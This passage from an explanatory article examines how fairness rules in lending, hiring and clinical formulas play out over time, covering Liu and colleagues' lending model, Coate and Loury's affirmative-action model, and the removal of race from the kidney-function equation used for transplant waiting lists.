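The bank has a break-even point too. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on borrowers who repay more than 80% of the time. Without a fairness rule, it would never lend to people whose scores would fall on average, but it would also turn away people who repay between 67% and 80% of the time, whose scores would rise on average. A fairness rule helps a group when it makes the bank lend to these people, and starts to harm the group when it makes the bank lend to people who repay less than 67% of the time.

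### Three lending rules

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 100 from a disadvantaged group A and 900 from group B. A default again costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. In the last column, 1 equals the earnings from one repaid loan.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group A | Share of group B | Average score change per loan | Bank's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 70% | +52.5 | +0.5 |
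| 70% | 45% | 30% | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 45% | none | −82.5 | −2.5 |

The next table shows the most profitable way for the bank to follow each rule.

| Rule | Loans, group A / B | Average score change in group A | Bank's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10% / 70% | +5.3 | 320 |
| Equal opportunity | 55% / 70% | +8.6 | 297.5 |
| Demographic parity | 70% / 70% | −3.8 | 260 |

With no fairness rule, the bank lends only to people who repay 90% of the time. These loans reach 75% of the people in group B who would repay. Equal opportunity requires the same percentage in group A, which the bank meets by lending to everyone in A's top two rows. These borrowers' scores rise on average, so A does better than with no fairness rule. Demographic parity requires loans for 70% of group A, so the bank must also lend to 15 people who will probably default. Their losses outweigh the gains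 of A's other borrowers, so the rule does active harm to the group.

The result depends on how large group A is. The bank could also equalise lending rates by refusing people in group B, but this is expensive when B supplies 90% of the applicants. If A made up between a sixth and a half of applicants, the cheapest way to satisfy demographic parity would be to lend to 55% of each group. A's scores would then rise by 8.6 points on average, the same as under equal opportunity, though fewer people in B would get loans. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that demographic parity can cause active harm when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

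Equal opportunity can also backfire by reducing lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group A repay 90% of the time and the rest always default, while in group B 40% repay 90% of the time and the rest repay 60% of the time. A profit-maximising bank lends to 30% of A and 40% of B, which reaches everyone in A who would repay but only half of those in B. The cheapest way to equalise the share of repayers who get loans is to level down by refusing half of A's good borrowers. This cuts A's lending rate, which was already lower than B's, from 30% to 15%.

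Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither rule is always better than the other. To predict the result, a regulator needs to know how repayment rates vary within each group, how large the groups are, and how much a default harms the lender and the borrower.

### The simulation on American credit scores

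Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black and White non-Hispanic people, treating them as 18% and 82% of the population. They estimated repayment rates from the share of people at each score who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and maximum profit raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither fairness rule lowered the score. At that cost, the bank needs a 91% repayment rate to break even, so it lends cautiously to everyone and can match the White group's lending rate with fewer risky loans to Black applicants.

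The scores and default rates in this simulation are real, but the researchers chose the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, the break-even rate would be one in two, and many loans that count as harmful in the simulation would count as helpful. The default data also record whether people fell behind on any account, not whether they would have repaid one more loan. The bank in the model can only approve or refuse, whereas a real lender can also offer a smaller loan or change the interest rate.

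A lender would also have trouble adopting these rules openly. Liu and colleagues note that separate thresholds for each group may face legal challenges, much like race-specific prices on Airbnb.

### Scores and welfare

A higher credit score is useful, but people borrow because they need the money. Someone who keeps a job by borrowing to repair a car may be better off even after a default. Counting only scores can therefore overstate the harm from lending to risky borrowers. It can also understate the harm, since a family that defaults may face debt collectors or lose its home.

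*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that every fairness rule of this kind assumes something about what loans are worth. Demographic parity treats a loan as equally valuable to everyone who gets one, while equal opportunity treats it as valuable only to people who repay. The true values are private, so a regulator will always get them somewhat wrong. A large enough error can hurt the group the rule is meant to protect, even if nobody's credit score changes.

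Suppose a bank lends to 50 of every 100 people in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B. People in B mostly borrow to start businesses, so a loan is worth twice as much to them, and B gets more benefit from lending (80 units compared with A's 50). A regulator who values all loans equally concludes that B is disadvantaged and requires equal rates. The bank settles on 45 for each, which takes loans away from A, the group that was getting less benefit.

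Ben-Porat and colleagues also prove that a fairness rule helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator's assumed values and the true ones agree on which group is disadvantaged. Their basic model assumes that a loan benefits any applicant on average, since a rational person would not apply for something harmful. This assumption is their main disagreement with Liu and colleagues, in whose model a loan leaves the riskiest borrowers worse off. The case for worrying about too much lending is stronger if many applicants overestimate their chances of repaying than if they judge their own interests well.

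### Scores that are wrong

Mistakes in credit scores can strengthen the case for a fairness rule. Suppose a bank's score implies that some people in group A repay 60% of the time, but they really repay 80% of the time. The bank expects a loan to lower their scores by 15 points on average, when it would actually raise them by 30. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank which underestimates a group's scores lends too little to that group, both when it maximises profit and when it follows demographic parity. The proof for equal opportunity needs an extra condition. A rule that increases lending to such a group therefore has more room to help before it does harm.

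*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) reports that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, is less accurate for minority applicants, with a fit 7% to 9% worse. To include people whose mortgage applications had failed, the study used defaults on other debts, such as car loans. A worse fit means that errors are larger, not that scores are too low on average. Noisy scores underrate some good borrowers and overrate some bad ones. The finding is therefore a more direct argument for better data on minority applicants than for a lower threshold for all of them.

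### Many rounds of lending

Liu and colleagues followed borrowers through a single round of lending, partly because over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's rule. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated the same lending problem over many rounds, with each borrower's new score affecting later applications. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a summary of the study by one of its co-authors, reports two findings.

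A bank that followed equal opportunity gave the disadvantaged group significantly more loans than a profit-maximising bank did, but the gap between the groups' credit scores widened. Srinivasan notes that how good the rule looks therefore depends on whether one measures loans or scores. In Liu and colleagues' data, equal opportunity had done about as well as profit maximisation for the Black group's scores, so the rule does not always cause this damage. The effect depends on the starting scores and on how long the bank applies the rule.

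Second, a bank can satisfy equal opportunity every year and still violate it over the whole period. The invented figures below show how many people would repay a loan and how many of them got one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Both years | 240 of 400 (60%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |

Most of A's good borrowers applied in the year the bank was strict, and most of B's applied in the year it was generous. An auditor would find no gap in either year alone, but a gap of 20 percentage points in the two years combined.

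*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) also reports, from simulations, that lending policies which meet a fairness test at every step can widen the credit gap over time. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a bank observes repayment only among the people it lends to, so it can look fair among its own borrowers while being unfair to the population as a whole. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lender whose decisions change people's wealth and behaviour. Lending policies that accounted for later wealth produced more equal long-run results than policies that accounted only for approvals.

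These studies share a weakness, which is that simulated borrowers do whatever the programmer specified. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for running such simulations, warns that the results are only as valid as the model of the environment. Several studies that reuse Liu and colleagues' lending problem therefore do not independently confirm that real borrowers would behave this way.

### Building delayed effects into training

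If the goal is to improve later outcomes, a bank could aim for them directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that it maximise the disadvantaged group's average score gain while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the first example above, a bank willing to give up 22.5 units of profit would lend to the 55% of group A above the two-in-three break-even point. But the bank would have to know in advance how a loan changes each borrower's score.

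Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, replace that knowledge with past records. Their method, ELF, needs to know what an earlier model decided for each applicant and what happened to the applicant later, such as their savings rate two years on. The bank chooses a minimum average outcome for each group and a tolerated risk of error, say 10%. ELF then works in three steps:

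1. It divides the records into two parts and uses the first to train a new model that is accurate and seems likely to meet the minimum.
2. It uses the second part to estimate what would have happened under the new model, by giving each record a weight equal to the new model's probability of making the recorded decision divided by the old model's probability.
3. It calculates a cautious estimate of the new model's effect on each group. If this meets the minimum, ELF returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

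For the second step, suppose the old model approved half of a certain type of applicant and the new one would approve 80%. Each approved applicant gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and each rejected applicant gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If approved applicants later saved 10% of their income and rejected ones saved 5%, the estimated average savings rate under the new model is 0.5 × 1.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5% = 9%, compared with 7.5% under the old model.

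This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one might make. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a score below 600 has no records of such loans to reweight, and would have to make some first. The method also assumes that a decision has the same effect under both models, and that the world has not changed since the bank collected its data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is demanding, because long-term outcomes take a long time to collect. Amsterdam's welfare model went wrong on applicants only a year or two newer than those in its test.

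The researchers tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, using a model that predicted who would find a full-time job. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke the limits on delayed harm. Methods that enforced ordinary fairness metrics always broke at least the limit for Black youth. ELF was less accurate when data were scarce. With 1,000 records, its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank as the data grew.

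However, the delayed effects in this test were artificial. The researchers calculated them with a formula that mixed the model's own prediction, weighted at 90% in the main experiment, with random noise. The test shows that ELF's statistics work when its assumptions hold, but not that anyone leaving foster care would be better off.

### How people respond to a rule

Liu and colleagues' model assumes that borrowers don't change their behaviour in response to the bank's rule, but real borrowers might. Dankloff et al., in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, point out that applicants may stop applying to a lender they consider unfair, which most lending models ignore. A lower threshold could also encourage people to improve their credit because a loan is now within reach, or make them less careful because they expect to get one anyway. Researchers in a 2020 study,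 described in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, called these the "leg-up" and "lack of motivation" effects and found that imposing fairness helped only when the leg-up effect was stronger.

Some fairness metrics try to account for people's effort. Gohar and colleagues describe one called equal improvability, which requires that the same share of rejected people in each group could qualify with limited effort. The metric measures whether people could improve, but not whether they will think it worthwhile.

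Economists studied that question long before anyone debiased an algorithm. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, model employers who decide which workers get a better job. Workers first choose whether to train for it, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their beliefs about each group. If s is the score a worker needs, the value of training is

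value of the better job × (chance of reaching s if trained − chance of reaching s if untrained)

This is small when the standard is so high that hardly anyone gets the job or so low that nearly everyone does.

A stereotype can sustain itself even if the two groups start out identical. If employers believe that few people in group A have trained, they set a higher standard for that group. Training becomes less rewarding for group A, so fewer of them train, which makes the employers' belief correct. No single employer can break this pattern, because workers train before they know who will employ them.

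### A quota that weakens the incentive to train

A government might respond with demographic parity, a quota requiring employers to promote the same share of each group. Coate and Loury show with an example that this can fail. The version here adds dollar amounts to their set-up. A promotion is worth $7,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Trained workers pass the test 70% of the time, untrained workers fail it 80% of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer loses 1.5 times as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one. Group A is 4% of the workforce.

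| | Group B | Group A, no quota | Group A, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom employers promote | Passes and unclear results | Passes only | Passes, unclear results and 21% of fails |
| How much training raises the chance of promotion | 80 points | 70 points | 63 points |
| Share who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Share promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |

Without the quota, training is worth 0.8 × $7,000 = $5,600 to workers in group B, so the 56% whose training costs less than that choose to train. For group A it is worth $4,900, so 49% train.

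When the quota begins, employers first promote workers in group A with unclear results. This is not enough to reach 65%, so they also promote some who failed the test. Promoting fewer people from group B instead would cost them more, because B is so much larger. Now that workers in A can fail the test and still get the job, fewer of them train. Employers must then promote more of those who fail, which further weakens the incentive to train, until the share of A who train settles at 44%.

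The gap in promotions has closed, but the gap in training has grown from 7 to 12 percentage points. If the government ended the quota, employers would go back to promoting only those in group A who pass. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

The quota still raises the average benefit to workers in group A, after training costs, from about $1,200 to about $3,600. But it does not achieve Coate and Loury's goal of ending the stereotype so that the policy can be temporary. A government that cared only about who holds good jobs could reasonably keep the quota.

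### When the quota works

The result changes if a promotion is worth $6,000 and employers gain $4 for every $5 they risk losing. Before the quota, 42% of group A and 48% of group B train. Under the quota, group A's share rises to 48%, employers come to see the groups as equally skilled, and the government can end the policy without reversing the gains.

When employers relax their standard, more workers reach it, but fewer may train. If relaxing the standard always increases the share promoted, even after workers adjust their training, two groups with equal promotion rates must face the same standard. They then have the same incentive to train, and the stereotype disappears. The first example doesn't meet this condition, since employers promote 65% of both groups under different standards.

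Coate and Loury conclude that, as a rule of thumb, a quota will eliminate the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training would be a bad investment for the average worker even under the strongest possible incentive. The examples differ on the second condition. Training costs an average of $5,000 in both, but it is worth at most $5,600 in the first and $4,800 in the second.

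Quotas do better in other models. Liu and colleagues cite Hu and Chen (2018), who prove that in their model, demographic parity in a temporary labour market leads to lasting equality in the permanent one.

Coate and Loury also compare quotas with subsidies. Paying employers to promote people from group A can backfire like a quota, because it encourages them to lower the standard. Paying workers in group A who earn a promotion generally works better, since it makes training more rewarding at any standard. But it fails when employers stereotype a group so badly that they promote none of its members, because a bonus cannot motivate people who have no chance of promotion. In that case, a quota may be the only way to make progress.

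Coate and Loury reject the simplest remedy, requiring the same standard for everyone, because a regulator cannot see everything an employer considers. But if an employer relied on an algorithm and the law required it to keep the data and the model, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose, a regulator could check whether both groups faced the same threshold. Regulators would then have less need for a rule about results, at least where the algorithm makes the final decision.

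### Evidence from real people

Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested the model in the laboratory in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. They easily reproduced the outcome in which the quota ends the stereotype, but could not reproduce the patronising one, because participants invested in training more often than the theory predicts. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect: people put extra value on a sure thing. In the example above, workers in group A who train are certain of promotion under the quota, while those who do not train have a 37% chance. A person who dislikes uncertainty might train even if it costs slightly more than it is worth on average.

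In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) tested subsidies to firms that hired workers from a group facing discrimination. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination, and their size and duration made little difference. But the important test for Coate and Loury's question is whether such gains last after a subsidy ends.

There is much less field evidence. No published study up to late 2026 appears to have followed borrowers' credit scores after a real lender adopted demographic parity or equal opportunity. The hiring model is also hard to test in the field, because much of the relevant training, such as how hard someone worked at school, is invisible to both researchers and employers.

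There is better evidence that lenders and employers respond to rules in ways that can hurt the people the rules are meant to help. In *Regulating Credit*, Cherry (2024) studied American states that enforced interest rate limits and closer oversight on nonbank personal lenders. Lenders with advanced screening technology left those markets. The remaining lenders relied more on traditional credit scores and knew less about who would default, and borrowers with poor credit faced higher prices and got fewer loans. Ben-Porat and colleagues cite a 2016 study of hiring by Doleac and Hansen. It found that bans on asking about criminal records, like those Agan and Starr studied, reduced minority applicants' chances of getting a job.

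These findings cast doubt on the assumption in Liu and colleagues' model that the bank stays in the market and follows whatever rule it faces. A real lender can also raise its prices, change how it screens applicants, or leave. But neither policy was a group fairness rule, so the findings do not show that demographic parity would lower anyone's credit score.

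## Removing race from a kidney-function formula

Most of the lending studies used simulated borrowers, but in this case researchers followed a correction through to the treatment real patients received. The tool was a short clinical formula for kidney function, not a learned AI model, but the American transplant network tracked the effects of changing it nationally. The older versions raised the kidney-function estimates of Black patients, which could delay their entry into the queue for a transplant. Hospitals adopted a race-free version, and a later rule credited Black patients already on the waiting list with the time they had lost. Their transplant rate then rose, and the evidence suggests this was mostly because of the later rule.

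### The race term

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes a lot of work, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (Williams, 2023) lists the thresholds that guidelines set for the estimate. A GFR below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, and patients with a GFR below 30 should see a specialist. Patients with a GFR of 20 or less can join the transplant list before they need dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood.

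Researchers had found that Black Americans have more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other people with the same measured GFR. A 1999 equation therefore raised Black patients' estimates by 21%, and its 2009 successor raised them by 16%. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation refitted without race. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it as

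eGFR = 142 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female)

where S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The exponent α matters only when creatinine is low. The 2009 equation has the same form with slightly different numbers, plus a factor of 1.159 for Black patients.

Take a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times κ.

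2009 equation: 141 × 4^−1.209 × 0.9929^50 × 1.159 = 21.4

2021 equation: 142 × 4^−1.200 × 0.9938^50 = 19.7

He qualifies for the list under the new equation but not under the old one. A White man with the same age and creatinine had an estimated GFR of 18.5 under the old equation, so he already qualified. The table shows the creatinine level at which a 50-year-old man's estimated GFR falls to 20.

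| | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.81 | 3.37 |
| 2021 equation | 3.56 | 3.56 |

If each man's estimate falls by two points a year, the Black man qualifies about ten months sooner under the new equation than under the old one, and the White man about eight months later. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, found this earlier qualification in 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, whose estimates fell to 20 significantly sooner when calculated without the race term.

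### Giving back lost time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, banned race-based estimates from July 27, 2022. As with Airbnb's race-blind pricing tool, ignoring race was not enough. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black people who were already listed. Priority for a deceased donor's kidney depends largely on time spent waiting, so someone who had started late because of the old equation would have stayed behind.

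OPTN therefore changed how kidney-function estimates determine a candidate's place in the queue. From January 5, 2023, every kidney transplant programme had to search the records of its Black candidates for an old test result that was above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. If they found one, the candidate's waiting time would count from the date of that test. Good Morning America reported one case in which a woman's start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

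Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, and two news reports on a later study give the totals.

| | First year | By June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People credited with time | 13,528 | 21,119 |
| Median time gained | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| Credited people who received a kidney | 2,867 | 7,484 |

In the first year, a quarter of the credited registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. The last row does not measure the rule's effect, because many of these people would have received a kidney anyway.

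### What happened to transplant rates

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the effect in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using records of 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. In an interrupted time series analysis, they fitted one trend before the policy started and another afterwards, then measured the jump between them. HealthDay (2026) reports a jump of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The rate among everyone else rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then fell at the same pace, so Black candidates kept their relative gain.

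Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They compared 14 months before the rule with 14 months after it, adjusting for traits such as age, diagnosis and insurance. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black adults, but not for similar non-Black candidates who had waited equally long.

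According to ConsultantLive, Khazanchi and colleagues found that transplants from deceased donors increased, while those from living donors did not change significantly. This supports the idea that the credits caused the rise, because waiting time matters for kidneys from deceased donors, but a living donor usually chooses the recipient.

The timing fits this explanation less well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the rate rose "right after the policy change". But by Howell's monthly counts, OPTN had processed only 598 of the first year's 14,701 credits by the end of March 2023. Either the rate actually rose more gradually, or something else contributed. The study also had only a year of data from before the rule, which makes the earlier trend hard to estimate.

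### Separating the equation from the credits

OPTN's *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compares the two years before the race-free equation took effect on July 27, 2022 with the two years after. The waiting-time rule took effect less than six months after the equation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
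| Black candidates listed before starting dialysis | 25.4% | 28.6% |
| Transplants to Black patients | 13,993 | 16,488 |
| Transplants to everyone else | 35,303 | 38,133 |
| Black candidates who received a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing | 23.7% | 26.9% |

Transplants rose by 18% for Black patients and 8% for everyone else. If Black patients' share of transplants had not changed, they would have received about 980 fewer kidneys over the two years.

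The equation probably explains much of the change in the first row, since it lets Black patients qualify at an earlier stage of disease. It can explain less of the rise in transplants so far. The average wait for a kidney is three to five years, so most people who joined the list sooner because of the new equation would not have reached the front by mid-2024. The credits, by contrast, moved up people who had already been waiting.

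The last row is weak evidence for either change. Asian candidates' chance of a transplant within a year rose just as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although neither change was meant to help them.

There is also no good evidence yet that fewer people died. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) write in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives of Black patients". That is plausible, because people generally live longer with a transplant than on dialysis. But in Li's figures, deaths per 100 patient-years on the waiting list fell for both groups, from 5.14 to 4.27 for Black candidates and from 6.35 to 5.17 for White candidates. Lyden and colleagues also found no apparent difference in waiting-list deaths between Black and non-Black candidates after the rule. These figures leave out survival after a transplant, where much of the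 benefit would appear.

### Patients the rule missed or reached late

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received credit. Some had never lost waiting time, and others had lost it but could not prove it. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black candidates whose records one large Chicago hospital had to review. Of these, 109 gained time, and the hospital could find no qualifying test result for another 104. Before the hospital reviewed the remaining candidates' records, 26 had received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died.

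A test result can be missing because another clinic holds it, or because nobody tested the patient until the kidneys had failed. The rule therefore favoured people with regular medical care. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) quotes Khazanchi as saying that, for this reason, the rule might be making some inequities "a little bit worse". *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes research by Jesse Schold, who found that the share of candidates credited varied between transplant centres. Some centres may have been better at finding old results, or may have had more patients who qualified.

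All 230 active programmes had attested by January 2024 that they had submitted every credit due. They must still do so for new candidates, but *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) reports that some programmes may not have been telling patients whether they qualified. OPTN proposed requiring programmes to tell patients, including everyone listed since January 4, 2024. Several transplant organisations objected that contacting past candidates would strain their staff. OPTN kept the requirement and set a deadline of September 11, 2026 (OPTN, 2025), so some patients may have waited more than two years to find out.

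### Effects on other patients

A deceased donor's kidney can go to only one person, so moving some candidates forward should move others back. Physicians writing in an editorial alongside Khazanchi's study said the results debunked this "zero-sum" worry. The results are evidence against a large loss for other candidates. About 31% of candidates in the study were Black, so if every extra kidney had come from someone else on the list, the transplant rate for others would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 (5.3 × 31 / 69). Instead it rose slightly. But Khazanchi cautioned that the supply of kidneys was growing, and transplants rose 11% in Li's totals after the equation changed. Other candidates might therefore have gained more without the credits.

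The new equation also changed diagnoses far beyond the transplant list. Williams cites a projection that 434,000 more Black adults would count as having chronic kidney disease, while 5.51 million other adults would lose the diagnosis, a net fall of about 5.1 million. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites a fall of only 2.7 million, from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, so the size of the change is uncertain.

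Losing a diagnosis can spare a healthy person needless worry or deprive a sick person of treatment. A changed estimate can also affect which drugs and trials are open to someone. If a trial requires an estimate of at least 60, a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 1.5 becomes ineligible under the new equation, because his estimate falls from 61.7 to 56.4. A White man of the same age with a level of 1.4 becomes eligible, because his estimate rises from 57.9 to 61.2.

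Doses of drugs that leave the body through the kidneys can change in the same way, since a lower estimate usually means a smaller dose. However, many doses did not change, because doctors often set them with the 1976 Cockcroft-Gault formula, which uses creatinine, age, weight and sex but not race. Accuracy is a wider problem for cancer drugs. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the data behind the newer equations typically left out people with cancer. The transplant data don't cover any of these effects, so their size is much less certain than the rise in transplants.

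### The dispute over accuracy

Williams argues that the task force made the formula worse. Compared with directly measured GFR, the old equation's estimates were too high by 3.7 points for Black people and 0.5 for others. The new equation's estimates are too low by 3.6 for Black people and too high by 3.9 for others. Removing race therefore increased the gap between the groups' average errors from about 3 points to 7.5. If that gap is the fairness metric, the new equation is more biased than the old one, even though it gives the same estimate to any two people of the same age, sex and creatinine level. Williams would prefer separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

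This objection is serious, especially for the White patients who now qualify later. It is less decisive for transplants, because the test data included few people near the threshold. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30.

Supporters of the change reply that race is a crude social category. The old equation gave the same 16% increase to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their ancestry or build. Williams answers that race improves the prediction whether as a biological or a social category, and thinks greater average muscle mass probably explains the higher creatinine. He acknowledges that the increase does not fit Black people in several African countries, which he attributes to lower muscle mass. But if muscle is the cause, the old equation would also have been inaccurate for a slightly built Black American, and race was a poor substitute for measuring something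 closer to kidney function.

Laboratories can do that with cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends much less on muscle. Race-free equations that combine it with creatinine are more accurate than the race-free creatinine equation and have smaller differences between groups. The test is relatively expensive and not widely available. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* reports that by 2023, 65.8% of surveyed laboratories had adopted the new creatinine equation and 7.3% had adopted the combined one. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation, without its adjustment for Black patients, and recommended more use of cystatin C.

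The rise in transplants does not settle this dispute, because the credits would have moved Black candidates forward whether or not the old estimates were wrong. Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who supported the change, told Oza that some opponents had said it would not resolve disparities, and the results are a good answer to them. Whether Black candidates were owed the credited waiting time depends on how accurate the old equation was near 20, and on whether two patients with the same creatinine should have had different places in the queue.

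### Other race-based tools

Oza reports that dozens of medical tools still use race, although KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from them. Khazanchi has been pressing for a similar remedy in race-based lung testing, which affects how much compensation workers receive. A new lung equation would change future claims, but workers who lost money under the old one would be paid only if someone reopened their cases.
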